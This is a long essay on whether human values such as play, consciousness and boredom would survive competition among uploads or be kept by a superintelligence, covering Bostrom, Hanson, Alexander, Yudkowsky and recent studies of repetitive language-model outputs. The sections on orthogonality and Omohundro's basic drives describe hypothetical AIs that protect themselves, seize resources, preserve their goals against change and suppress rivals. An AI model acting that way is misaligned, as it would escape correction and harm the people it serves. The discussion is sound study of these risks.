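Bostrom argued that our present comforts depend on a temporary mismatch between human desires and human circumstances. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks, but hardly anyone wants descendants in that abstract way. Given enough time in a fixed environment, people would evolve to want them. Pregnancy and childhood also slow population growth, which has allowed the economy to grow faster than the population and make the average person richer. Uploads would not have this limit, since their numbers could double in days or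 less. Even if they colonised space at the speed of light, their resources would grow only as a power of time, while their numbers could grow exponentially.

### Could showing off save art and play?

People danced and told jokes long before the present mismatch, so these habits must have had some evolutionary use. One explanation is that they are hard-to-fake signals of quality. Only a healthy peacock can grow an enormous tail, and perhaps only a clever person can be very funny. If posthumans also needed to signal their quality, competition itself might preserve comedy and music.

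Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt it. First, many such displays serve to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, posthumans might have less wasteful ways to prove their merits. A bank deciding on a loan already looks at statements and certificates and largely ignores the applicant's Rolex, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most showing off unnecessary. Third, the signals that posthumans used might have no value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

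The second reason is the strongest, but it covers only qualities that an auditor can measure. If nobody could tell by inspecting a mind whether it would come up with good ideas next year, a witty conversation might remain a useful test, but wit would last only until someone found a better test.

### How long would it take?

A small model shows what the argument needs. Suppose that outsourcers double in number each period. Eudaemonic agents, who keep consciousness and spend some of their resources on things they enjoy, grow by a factor of 2^0.9, or about 1.87. They start with a lead of 99 to 1. After t periods their lead is

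99 × 2^(0.9t) / 2^t = 99 / 2^(0.1t).

The two groups are equal when 2^(0.1t) = 99, which gives t = 10 × log₂ 99, or about 66 periods. If a period lasts a day, a group that starts with 99 per cent loses its majority in a little over two months.

But 66 doublings multiply a population by about 7 × 10¹⁹, which would turn a single outsourcer into roughly nine billion for every human now alive. No supply of computers and energy could keep up, so in a real contest the two groups would soon be competing for a limited stock. Suppose the stock supports 100 million minds, and that each period both groups grow and then shrink by the same proportion to fit. Their ratio changes exactly as before, but now the eudaemonic agents decline in absolute numbers. They fall from 99 million to 50 million after 66 periods and to one million after about another 66. The last one disappears around period 332.

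The size of the handicap affects only the timing. If enjoying life slowed growth by a tenth as much, so that eudaemonic agents grew by a factor of 2^0.99 per period, parity would come after about 663 periods, or less than two years at one period a day. If it didn't slow growth at all, parity would never come. The conclusion depends on whether consciousness and play cause any net slowdown in growth, and whether that slowdown lasts long enough.

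The two versions of the model also correspond to two ways of losing that Bostrom distinguished. In one, the fitter agents gradually take the resources of the eudaemonic agents, who die out. In the other, the eudaemonic agents survive, perhaps without falling in number, but their share of the population and wealth keeps shrinking. Bostrom thought that even the second would be a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would consume resources that others could have used for good lives.

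That judgement will persuade people who think the universe should hold as much good life as possible. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive might call the second outcome only a disappointment, as long as the survivors were safe. Bostrom doubted that they could stay safe for long next to much more powerful neighbours.

### Why he thought only a singleton could stop it

One remedy would be to prevent non-eudaemonic agents from arising at all. Advanced technology could help a good deal, since uploads could check every copy against the original, and engineers could encrypt the control systems of self-replicating machines so that any random change would disable them. But new kinds of agent can arise without copying errors, as modules combine in unexpected ways, people change as they learn, and new ideas spread. To prevent this, a society would have to ban experiment and enhancement,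 and Bostrom thought such a static world undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive now would gladly give up their leisure to make more copies of themselves, and he could see no practical and ethical way to remove them.

The other remedy is to change which traits succeed. Laws and customs already help to determine who prospers, so a society could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds of the eudaemonic type. In the model above, outsourcers double each period because each makes one new copy. A tax that prevented about 13 per cent of those copies would cut their growth to a factor of 2^0.9 per period, and the eudaemonic agents would keep their lead of 99 to 1. Bostrom did not want to eliminate outsourcers, and they could still do useful work.

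Bostrom offered three reasons not to leave it to people who value such a life to pay for it themselves. Powerful outsourcers might rob them, openly or by influencing legislation. Their values might drift, so that more of them or their descendants leave the eudaemonic life than join it. And everyone might want happy, playful minds to exist a million years from now but leave others to pay for them, as happens with any public good.

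A single country could not solve the problem by taxing its own outsourcers. If it spent the proceeds on concerts, it would grow by a factor of 2^0.9 per period while a neighbour without the tax doubled, so selection would favour the neighbour. A country that foresaw this might abolish the tax in advance. Bostrom inferred that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control what evolution selects, because it would have no rivals. The singleton might be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or even a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. He warned that creating one could also make oppression global and permanent, and left open whether anyone should work towards it now.

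Bostrom's "only" is slightly too strong. He himself described a war in which shifting coalitions compete for allies who can commit themselves permanently, perhaps by letting others scan their minds. Some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side and gain lasting security. He considered the victorious alliance a kind of singleton, reached by a wasteful and dangerous route. But a world of several powers, each able to defend what it already had, would not be a singleton. Eudaemonic agents might survive there, although they would miss most of the wealth still to come and their share of the total would shrink.

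People discussing Bostrom's later work ran into the same difficulty. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group, proposed treating all the copies of one person as a single citizen with fixed votes and a guaranteed income, so that a lineage that copied itself freely would impoverish only itself. Another commenter asked how less efficient lineages would defend their shares against more efficient ones. The proposer had assumed a monopoly of power that prevents crimes between lineages, and the reply was that this leads back to a singleton.

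### Disneyland and Moloch

Bostrom repeated and extended the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared a technologically brilliant society without consciousness to a Disneyland without children. According to the summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 18*, he also asked whether workers who remained conscious would enjoy working all the time. Employers would copy people who love their jobs, and uploads would not suffer from injuries, but it is unclear whether happiness makes anyone work harder. If it does not, competition gives no reason to expect workers to be happy. The chapter left the question open.

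*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) gave the argument its most widely read form that summer. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for competition that nobody controls. He asked readers to imagine rats that reach an island full of food, where they live at leisure and make art. They breed until food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out. Alexander's general rule is that when people can gain a competitive advantage by sacrificing something they value, those who do it prosper and the rest must follow or disappear. He also gave examples from business and arms races, but the rats most closely resemble Bostrom's uploads.

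Alexander also offered four reasons why this has not already happened. Resources are sometimes plentiful, bodies need food and sleep whatever their owners want, businesses have to please customers and workers, and people can agree on rules and enforce them. He expected technology to weaken all four. For instance, uploads could copy themselves until the surplus was gone, and an employer with robots would no longer have to please workers. His solution was a "Gardener", a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress its rivals. The Gardener would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and Alexander was much keener to have one than Bostrom had been in 2004.

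Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness could win if people are 95 per cent selfish, rather than the 100 per cent that Alexander apparently assumed. That small amount of goodwill helps where it is enough to stop people from cheating. It helps less with the rats, even if they all start out generous, because there will be fewer generous rats in the next generation if generosity even slightly lowers their chances of survival.

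*Meditations on Mot*, a parody of Alexander's essay, questions how much the name Moloch explains. Its speakers blame the world's problems on Mot, a god of missing technology, and agree that this is too vague to be useful. One then asks why the same objections do not apply to blaming everything on missing coordination. The criticism is fair for much of Alexander's essay, which uses one name for many different failures. It hardly affects Bostrom's argument, because he stated which agents compete, what they compete for, and which trait they lose.

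### Hanson's hard-working, human uploads

Alexander described one possible ending as Hanson's nightmare, though he admitted that Hanson did not see it as one. Hanson set out his own version in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is a brain emulation, or upload, and the book's economy of ems might double every few weeks. In the book, ems reject many values that we hold dear, but they have friendship, love, religion and status. Hanson claims in his summary that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em". According to Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Hanson expected at least 30 per cent of future situations to be "usefully informed" by his analysis if his main assumptions held, and at least 10 per cent in any case.

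Wages in this world are still close to subsistence, for the reasons Hanson gave in 1994. But poverty would be less unpleasant than it sounds, because ems need not go hungry or get sick, and a virtual penthouse costs almost nothing. The 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on Bayesian Investor described most ems as comfortable. In a reply there, someone who appears to be Hanson guessed that a typical income would be about 10 per cent above subsistence. Commenters on *Superintelligence 18* had earlier compared poor ems to slaves. One participant, whom another addressed as Robin, answered that most people in history were poor but did not live like slaves. When someone objected that ems who cared about luxury would lose to ems who ignored it, he said only that the surroundings must not be too distracting.

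Rest would survive competition because it keeps workers productive. Hanson cited research that mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent for each minute of work and recovers by 1 per cent for each minute of rest, so a worker needs to spend roughly a tenth of the day on breaks. Longer holidays might survive too, and Slate Star Codex describes an em who takes a holiday every day. Each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for twenty-four hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant leisure and works cheerfully for one day, yet at any moment 99.9 per cent of these ems are working. Someone who judges a life by the whole of what is remembered may find this acceptable, but anyone who counts the hours worked will see little difference from Bostrom's joyless workers except more pleasant memories.

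The economist Bryan Caplan thought Hanson had avoided the consequences of his own theory. He asked at Econlib (2016) why employers who copy only a tiny, hand-picked group would not choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson's 1994 article strengthens this objection because it predicts that kind of selection. But it also suggests an answer, because Hanson told would-be uploads to ask whether they could learn many new skills quickly and get along with people like themselves. If the best teams need curious and sociable members, selection will preserve those traits, along with any friendship that comes with them.

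*Superintelligence 18* quotes Hanson comparing people who reject the em world to parents who disown a child. He urged them to study their descendants' lives in detail before deciding, but said he could not confidently call them wrong if they still wanted to disown those descendants.

### What divides them

Hanson's ems remain human because engineers have copied a brain that they do not understand. They can adjust it slightly but cannot take it apart and keep the useful pieces. In 1994 Hanson wrote that the upload era would end once people could substantially modify minds, merge copies or split off "partials", or once human-level AI became cheap enough. He found it particularly hard to see beyond that point. Bostrom's outsourcers are made of such partials. The two men disagree less than they seem to, because Bostrom's scenario could come after much of what Hanson describes. Alexander blurred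 the two scenarios when he gave Hanson's ems full power to edit their own code.

So they disagree partly about whether human-like minds would remain efficient, and for how long. Hanson could point out that the upload era might feel very long to minds that run fast, even if it lasted only a few calendar years. But his scenario depends on uploads arriving before AI, which looks much less likely in 2026 than it did in 1994, since machines built without brain scans already do a good deal of paid intellectual work. If AI comes first, the competition may never include many human-like minds.

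The other premise is that consciousness is a competitive disadvantage. Hanson's ems are conscious more or less by definition. Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) describes an em as a computerised version of a brain's processes, including consciousness. In a second assessment at Econlib (2016), Caplan complained that the whole analysis tacitly assumes that ems are "just as human as you or me". He thought that if Hanson were really agnostic about this, about half the book would concern biological humans, and he estimated the actual share at about 2 per cent.

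There are three possibilities. Consciousness may come with any mind that is clever and flexible enough, in which case competition cannot remove it without removing the abilities that make a mind competitive. It may need an extra process or a particular architecture that a more efficient design could do without, in which case the growth model applies even if the design saves very little. Or it may neither help nor hurt. Competition would then not tend to eliminate it, but nothing would protect it, and a redesign for some other purpose could end it by accident. Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement supports the first possibility for a mind whose parts keep working as before. It gives little reason to expect the same of an upload that has sold its parts and rents better ones. Bostrom showed only that the survival of consciousness so far does not rule out that it uses extra resources.

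Play and love raise a similar question, but an economist could at least measure whether a team that jokes together produces more. Consciousness is harder to check. Hanson noted in 1994 that an accurate upload must act as if it feels, because it must act like the original brain. If a singleton subsidised conscious minds, minds that could only describe feelings convincingly would therefore apply too, and telling them apart would require a test for experience that nobody yet has.

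## Would a superintelligence keep human values of its own accord?

A singleton would subsidise play only if it cared about play or obeyed someone who did. If the singleton were a superintelligent machine, no rival could force it to give anything up, but it might never have had any interest in play, love or consciousness. Many people hope that intelligence itself would solve this problem, because a mind wise enough to run the world would see what is worth having in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky initially shared that hope but later became its best-known critic.

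### The argument of 1997

In 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of posts about his earlier mistakes. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he recalls that by 1997 he already felt sure a superintelligence would be moral, and wanted to prove that building one was right. His argument went roughly like this:

1. Either life has a meaning or it does not.
2. If it does not, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility drops out of any calculation of expected value.
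3. So people should act as if life has a meaning, even though nobody knows what it is.
4. Humans have argued about it for thousands of years, so the problem is probably too hard for them.
5. So people should build a superintelligence to solve it.

By this argument, anyone who warned that the machine might wipe out humanity was saying either that extinction was right or that nothing was right or wrong. If nothing was right or wrong, they had no grounds for complaint.

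The mistake is in step 2. By "meaning" Yudkowsky had in mind a reason that would move any mind at all. There may be no such reason, and people would still care about not being killed. Let p be the probability that such a reason exists, g the value of a machine that finds it and acts on it, and h the value of a machine that finds nothing and does something else. The expected value of building the machine is then

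p × g + (1 − p) × h.

Yudkowsky set h to zero. But if h includes everyone's death, most people would give it a large negative value, so the decision to build depends on p after all.

He later traced this to his assumption that an argument able to compel any mind is the same thing as what people mean by "right". He had also seen morality, consciousness and existence as linked mysteries beyond human concepts, so it seemed natural to leave all three to a better mind.

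### What changed his mind

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, according to his essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*. It occurred to him that Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, would probably prefer not to die even if life were meaningless. Yudkowsky did not want to betray a man who was helping him, so he began to work out how programmers might give an AI a fallback morality in case pure logic gave it no motives. He now thinks his reasons hardly mattered, and that the work was important because it made him think about morality in enough detail to write it into a machine.

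In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long technical document on how to do that. He still regarded the work as insurance. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, this let him admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 per cent, without having to face one large mistake. Even in 2002 he was not sure that his original plan would have failed.

These are recollections, and Yudkowsky warns that he is unsure of the order of events and cannot bear to read his old writing. But his January 2002 page about fun supports them. He wrote there that if morality turned out to be objective, fun would probably have little to do with the real problem, and his paper would be irrelevant. He still thought the universe might contain a right answer unrelated to anything people enjoy.

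According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he gave it up because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. In the story, a physical effect forced a chosen outcome to happen, and so also forced the earlier events that led to it. The effect did not think, and it had not evolved. Until then he had compared only human intelligence and natural selection, and had treated them as opposites. The third example helped him see that all three were "optimization processes", which squeeze the future into a narrow region of what is possible.

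This way of speaking removed an ambiguity. Nobody would expect the device in his story to ask whether its goals were good, or to notice that its programmers had meant something else, but people who define intelligence as achieving goals can easily suppose that an intelligent machine would. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a model that links actions to outcomes, together with a utility function that ranks the outcomes. With a different utility function, the same model would steer the world toward different outcomes. He concluded that his own 1997 design would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

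Yudkowsky's later view is compatible with the existence of moral truths. A machine might work out exactly what people mean by "wrong" and use the knowledge only to predict when they will object. He also asked how a mind with no starting point in morality would recognise moral truth. It would need some idea of which methods are likely to find it, and someone would have to supply that idea. He saw little reason to call its answer morality if no human argument could ever support it.

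### Any goal, more or less

Bostrom named the general claim the "orthogonality thesis" in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The standard example is a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand Shakespeare better than any critic and still value his manuscripts only as material for paperclips.

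Even people who rejected Yudkowsky's wider fears accepted part of this. When Yudkowsky challenged Bryan Caplan to say which steps of his argument he rejected, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". He found the other statements under the same heading too full of jargon to judge, but assumed that they all meant about the same thing. One of them was a somewhat different claim, that "moral internalism" is false, meaning that a mind can judge an act to be right without having any motive to do it. A philosopher who accepts internalism could still believe that a paperclip maximiser is possible, provided it never makes moral judgements of its own.

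Bostrom admitted some exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to become stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Some philosophers believe that a fully rational being would also recognise what is worth wanting. They might refuse to call a paperclip maximiser rational, but this would not make it any worse at planning.

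A more serious limit is that the thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which are likely. A superintelligence's actual goals would depend on how people make it. Bostrom himself noted that an upload could be expected to inherit the motives of the person scanned, and experiments on today's AI systems can test whether machines trained on human writing inherit similar motives.

Yudkowsky also treats the goal as a separate, replaceable component. He acknowledged that human minds are not built this way. People often come to want different things as they learn more, and a machine whose goals were not separate from its knowledge might change in the same way. That is a reason to doubt that every intelligent machine will keep its first goal, but not to expect its goals to become more like ours.

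In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems of almost any kind would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their own utility functions. The last tendency is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence with a definite goal would abandon it on noticing that it was silly. A paperclip maximiser would rewrite its goal only if it expected the change to produce more paperclips, which would almost never be the case.

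In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares Yudkowsky's attitude to that of Werner Herzog, who directed a film about a man who lived among wild bears until one of them ate him. Herzog thought the man had not taken nature's indifference seriously. Yudkowsky mistrusts intelligence alone in the same way. If kindness is not already among a mind's goals, he does not expect it to appear as the mind gets smarter.

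### Asking humanity

If a machine would not find human values by itself, somebody has to put them in. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) explained how he would try to do this without listing the values. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who gives him box A follows Fred's decision but doesn't give him what he wanted. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and extended the idea to everything people care about.

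The coherent extrapolated volition of humanity is, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. An AI guided by it would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree, and would take account of people's wishes about their own wishes. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but says it is to protect others. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan once his hatred had faded, the plan is not part of his volition.

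Yudkowsky introduced three measures of how far to trust such a forecast:

- spread, which is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is
- muddle, which is how far it contradicts itself
- distance, which is how hard it would be to explain to the person today

All three would weaken a request to act more than they would weaken a request not to act. If our unimaginably distant successors had an 80 per cent chance of adoring cheesecake for reasons we could not follow, an AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, though it might well stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. The AI would also have to consider more than the number of people who held each preference, because a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent.

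He preferred this to a set of rules because he thought rules would leave too much out. He imagined human motivation as a sum of hundreds of parts, U₁ to U₂₄₅. Ten well-chosen commandments might capture something like the first ten, and a powerful AI would then ignore U₁₁ to U₂₄₅. It might, for instance, keep everyone safe from harm but allow nobody any freedom. He expected real attempts to go much worse. An AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

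Agar's objection to Bostrom applies to this proposal too, because the Fred who does the judging has changed a great deal. If that Fred has outgrown football and jokes, it isn't clear that today's Fred should lose them on his say-so. Yudkowsky's measure of distance gives some protection, because wishes that today's Fred could not understand would have little effect. But the forecast could still be wrong about which changes Fred would accept. Nobody knows whether billions of people would agree on much if they were all better informed. If they did not, Yudkowsky planned for the AI to stop or call its programmers. He also described the essay as obsolete two days after writing it, and left both the old version and the correction in the text.

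In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, guessed that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on friendliness first would probably finish too late to matter. Yudkowsky replied that doing the right thing is not a module that someone can add to an AI, because "it is the AI". If he was right, nobody could get a friendly AI sooner by building a powerful one first and adding friendliness later. But a group that cared less about friendliness could still finish first.

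### Three minds that are almost human

In *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 post, Yudkowsky argued that even a machine with nearly all of human value could produce a future with almost nothing of worth. He described three such minds, each lacking one part of human value.

One hypothetical superintelligence has every human value except boredom. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach. The experience might be wonderful and worth having once, but not worth repeating forever.

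Yudkowsky imagined another mind that knows which feelings people enjoy but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, helped a friend or found the perfect lover, but it has done none of these things. He said it had become its own experience machine, a reference to the tank in Nozick's thought experiment.

The last one values everything people value except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but no conscious being is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky conceded that he did not know whether such a mind was possible, since consciousness still confused him. If Chalmers is right that a working copy of a brain would be conscious, the mind in this example would have to make its discoveries in some way other than by copying how a brain works.

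Yudkowsky said that more than one kind of omission would be fatal by itself, but not that every omission would be. His claim depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a future scores 0.9 out of 1 on each of ten things people care about. If its overall value is the average, losing one of the ten completely lowers it from 0.9 to 0.81, a modest loss. If its value is the product, it falls from about 0.35 to zero. In 2004 Yudkowsky had written human values as a sum, but his three cases work only if some values multiply. This is plausible for consciousness, since most people would see no value in a party that nobody experiences. It is much less clear for the other cases. A strict hedonist would say that a universe filled with one repeated blissful moment is extremely good, and a reader of *In Praise of Boredom* wrote that, once we had met our obligations to prevent suffering, he saw no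 reason not to turn ourselves into whatever feels best.

The other part of the argument is that the loss would be permanent. If people lose interest in music for a century, they can return to it, because other things they value may lead them back. A powerful optimiser that gives no weight to music would use the concert halls for something else and have no reason to bring music back. Yudkowsky therefore rejected the reply that a future without human values might be strange and splendid. He thought that only minds with something like our values would create a splendid future. People still disagree about how much it matters whether our successors share our values.

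### Where boredom comes from

Of the three cases, boredom seems the one a superintelligence is most likely to keep of its own accord, because it looks useful and a mind that got stuck on one activity would surely do badly. Yudkowsky's answer in *In Praise of Boredom* begins with evolution, which cannot plan ahead and works by giving animals feelings. Sex led to children for long enough that people came to want it for its own sake, and they still want it when they use contraception. Similarly, ancestors who kept trying new things found better food and methods, and their descendants now want novelty even when it brings no advantage. Novelty has gone from an instrumental value to a final one, in a form that depends on our species' history.

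He suggested that aliens might have a different version of boredom. If they had no taste for novelty, each of them might play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever made, again and again, while unconscious machines searched for a better one. If they counted a change in the shade of a few pixels as something new, they would never feel bored, but we would find their civilisation extremely dull. Aliens with a stricter sense of repetition than ours might study one day in one human life and see no point in looking at another.

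"Sympathetic Minds", which he posted the day after "In Praise of Boredom", makes a similar case about sympathy. People understand one another largely by imagining themselves in the other person's place, using the same brain that produces their own feelings, so one person's pain can easily hurt another. A machine with a different design could predict a person's grief without feeling any itself.

### How much exploring does a goal require?

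Any mind with a goal has to decide when to stop looking for better methods and use the best one it has found. Specialists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Yudkowsky thought it would not produce human boredom.

Imagine a machine with T rounds to play. In each round it can try a new option or repeat an old one. Every option always pays the same amount, somewhere between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely, and the machine learns the amount by trying it. It tries k options and then repeats the best one for the remaining T − k rounds. The trial rounds pay 1/2 each on average, and the best of k options pays k/(k + 1) on average, so the expected total is

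k/2 + (T − k) × k/(k + 1).

This is largest when k is about √(2(T + 1)) − 1. For different numbers of rounds, the results are:

| Rounds | Best number to try | Share of all rounds | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 13% | 0.873 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% | 0.986 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,413 | 0.14% | 0.999 |

The longer the future, the smaller the share of it the machine should use to try new things. A machine that tried something new in every round would average only 0.5. If it can stop as soon as it finds something good enough, it explores even less. With 10,000 rounds ahead, it should accept the first option worth more than about 0.99, which takes around a hundred tries to find on average.

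Yudkowsky expected a paperclip maximiser to put a lot of thought into better ways of harvesting stars and making clips at first, and less as the improvements got smaller. It would then keep using the best method it knew, without finding this tedious.

But the result depends heavily on assuming that the options never change. If all the payoffs are redrawn every 100 rounds, the machine has to start again each time and should spend 13 of every 100 rounds exploring, for as long as the game lasts. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 1,300 tries instead of 140. If the payoffs change every 10 rounds, it should explore in 4 of every 10.

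It is worth searching for longer if payoffs have no upper limit, rather than a ceiling of 1, because there is always some chance of finding an option much better than any before. With exponentially distributed payoffs, for example, the best share of rounds to spend searching is about 26 per cent for 100 rounds and still about 13 per cent for 10,000.

So whether a superintelligence would keep looking for new things depends partly on whether its problem can be solved once and for all. Making paperclips might be such a problem. A machine that had rivals, or was trying to understand all of mathematics, would have much more reason to continue. But a powerful machine might be able to stop its surroundings from changing, though people might find such a world unbearable. In the example, the machine's reward is 0.986 per round in a stable world and 0.873 in one that changes every 100 rounds, so it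 could sacrifice up to about 0.11 of reward per round to prevent change without being worse off.

### Is that the boredom people have?

The first commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* (presumably Robin Hanson, since others called him Robin) asked whether Yudkowsky had described human boredom or only his own. He wrote that many people are happy to win the same way year after year, as long as it brings them money, status and sex. When they want something new, such as a car every year, he thought they want it as a sign of success and not to learn from it. Another reader made the same point about games, noting that some people play *Mario Kart* thousands of times while others need every new *Final Fantasy*.

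One reply was that the people Hanson had in mind do have new experiences from one year to the next, and would hate a life as repetitive as a single level of a video game. That is probably true of most of them, but Hanson's objection still weakens the list of three essential qualities. If many people mainly want to succeed and be admired, a future without a thirst for insight might be missing something that Yudkowsky values more than most people do. This does not imply that a superintelligence would share the tastes of Hanson's winners, who want other people's respect. A paperclip maximiser would value respect only as a means of getting paperclips.

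### Would any clever agent be curious?

Some readers on LessWrong thought Yudkowsky had dismissed the usefulness of boredom too quickly. One of them counted it among the basic drives that Omohundro had described. He argued that goal-seeking programs commonly get stuck on one activity, and that any agent that needs science, technology and spaceships will have to avoid this. He thought boredom would appear without programmers adding it, like the drive for energy and raw materials.

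His own example of a gold-mining machine shows the difficulty. He said the machine would get bored with unprofitable research but not with digging holes. A human miner is more likely to be bored by the holes, and may find the research fascinating even if it is never profitable. The machine does have something like boredom, in that it moves on when an activity stops being profitable. But people also value novelty that has no use, and a superintelligence would not keep that part of boredom for its usefulness.

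Another reader argued that human boredom approximates the best possible way of exploring, so a superintelligence would have a better version of it. He added that a paperclip maximiser might face mathematical problems with no general method of solution, and so would never run out of interesting things to do. He was told that in games, beginners have few coherent strategies and good players have many, but the variety often shrinks again as play approaches perfection. Computers have worked out perfect play for many chess endings, and the winning moves often look arbitrary even to experts. Players who compete to finish a video game quickly may spend months absorbed in finding a trick, but afterwards they only have to repeat it.

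Games have fixed rules, so they resemble the example in which options never change. They are good evidence about what happens when a problem can be solved, but we can infer little from them about how many of a superintelligence's problems would be solvable. If a superintelligence kept doing mathematics forever, it would retain a sort of curiosity, but it might use all of that mathematics to make paperclips.

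### Keeping the conditions instead of the values

A different proposal accepts that human values are hard to write down and suggests preserving the conditions that produced them. The LessWrong reader who made it noticed that Yudkowsky had answered people who thought boredom was rational, but not people who thought minds without boredom would lose out to minds with it. Yudkowsky's answer works only if one machine takes control so fast that it never has to compete.

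He looked for evidence among animals. Parrots, dogs and humans suffer when they have nothing to do, whereas spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem not to mind. The animals that get bored tend to have large brains, long lives and few young, and to live in varied surroundings where they have to learn what they need to know. He argued that if intelligent minds went on competing, they would keep changing one another's environment, and only those that kept learning would remain powerful. He therefore wanted researchers to find out which conditions give rise to intelligence, consciousness, curiosity and affection, and then try to keep those conditions in place. He thought that minds produced this way would be much more likely to be tolerable to us than minds produced by trying to list human values in a utility function.

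The exploration example supports part of this, because a machine whose rivals keep changing the payoffs should never stop exploring. The animal evidence is weaker. All these species are related, animals such as sea urchins can't report how they feel, and the inference that an animal lacks boredom rests partly on how seldom it moves. Intelligence also takes a lot of resources. In simulated contests where agents must use their own resources to think, the winner is often something very simple that copies itself quickly.

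The proposal also depends on the competition that Bostrom wanted a singleton to control. His joyless workers and mindless outsourcers might both be very good at learning. Continued competition could preserve curiosity because curiosity helps competitors win. Affection would survive only among minds that still needed allies and could not get the same loyalty from an enforceable contract. No one knows whether competition would favour consciousness, so rival machines might never run out of discoveries, but as with the third of Yudkowsky's minds, there might be nobody conscious to enjoy them.

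## What do today's AI systems show about inheriting human capacities?

Most people in that debate assumed that programmers would build an AI from scratch and write its goals themselves. Developers of today's large language models instead start with a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, and adjust them until the program is good at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, much of which people wrote. In later rounds of training, they also reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Nobody has to list the hundreds of parts of human motivation, because the text is full of them.

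Some human capacities could well carry over to AI systems. A program can better predict what a widow will write to her sister if it has some internal model of grief, and can better finish a joke if it has a model of what people find funny. But as Yudkowsky argued about sympathy, a program can predict feelings well without sharing them, just as an actor can speak exactly as a miser would and still be generous.

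A person or machine can imitate a value by producing the words and actions that usually go with it. They hold the value if something inside them steers their choices towards it, even when the situation is new, the question is worded differently or another choice would bring more reward. Imitating and holding a value look the same in familiar situations, so a test has to find cases where they would lead to different choices. The line between them isn't sharp. For example, children begin by copying their parents' manners, and many end up caring about other people's feelings. A machine might hold a value in this sense without feeling anything.

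### Fifty metaphors for time

A desire for novelty should show in what a system produces. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests people had made to a chatbot and gave 100 of them to more than 70 language models. Each model answered each request 50 times, on settings that allow a lot of randomness. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with identical answers scoring 1.

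In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models were asked to write a metaphor about time, most answers called time a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated part of this on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, and about four in five of the new metaphors for time included a river. The models do repeat themselves, but the researchers argue that the raw scores overstate how much. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.1, but a metaphor about a river and one about a thief score about 0.7 if both answer the same request, because they share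 a subject, length and tone. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs score above 0.8, compared with at least 61 per cent of all same-request pairs in the original study.

Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so many people might use that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid participants, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

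Even with a good human comparison, the experiment would not measure boredom, because each of the fifty answers came from a fresh start, with no record of the other forty-nine. A man with no memory might say "a river" every morning even if repetition bored him. The experiment measures the range of answers a system gives by default, which is narrower than the range it can give. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that asked for a startling poet's imagery, or for something other than what most models would write. Under the most effective prompts, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. A creature with Yudkowsky's kind of boredom would vary its answers without such prompts.

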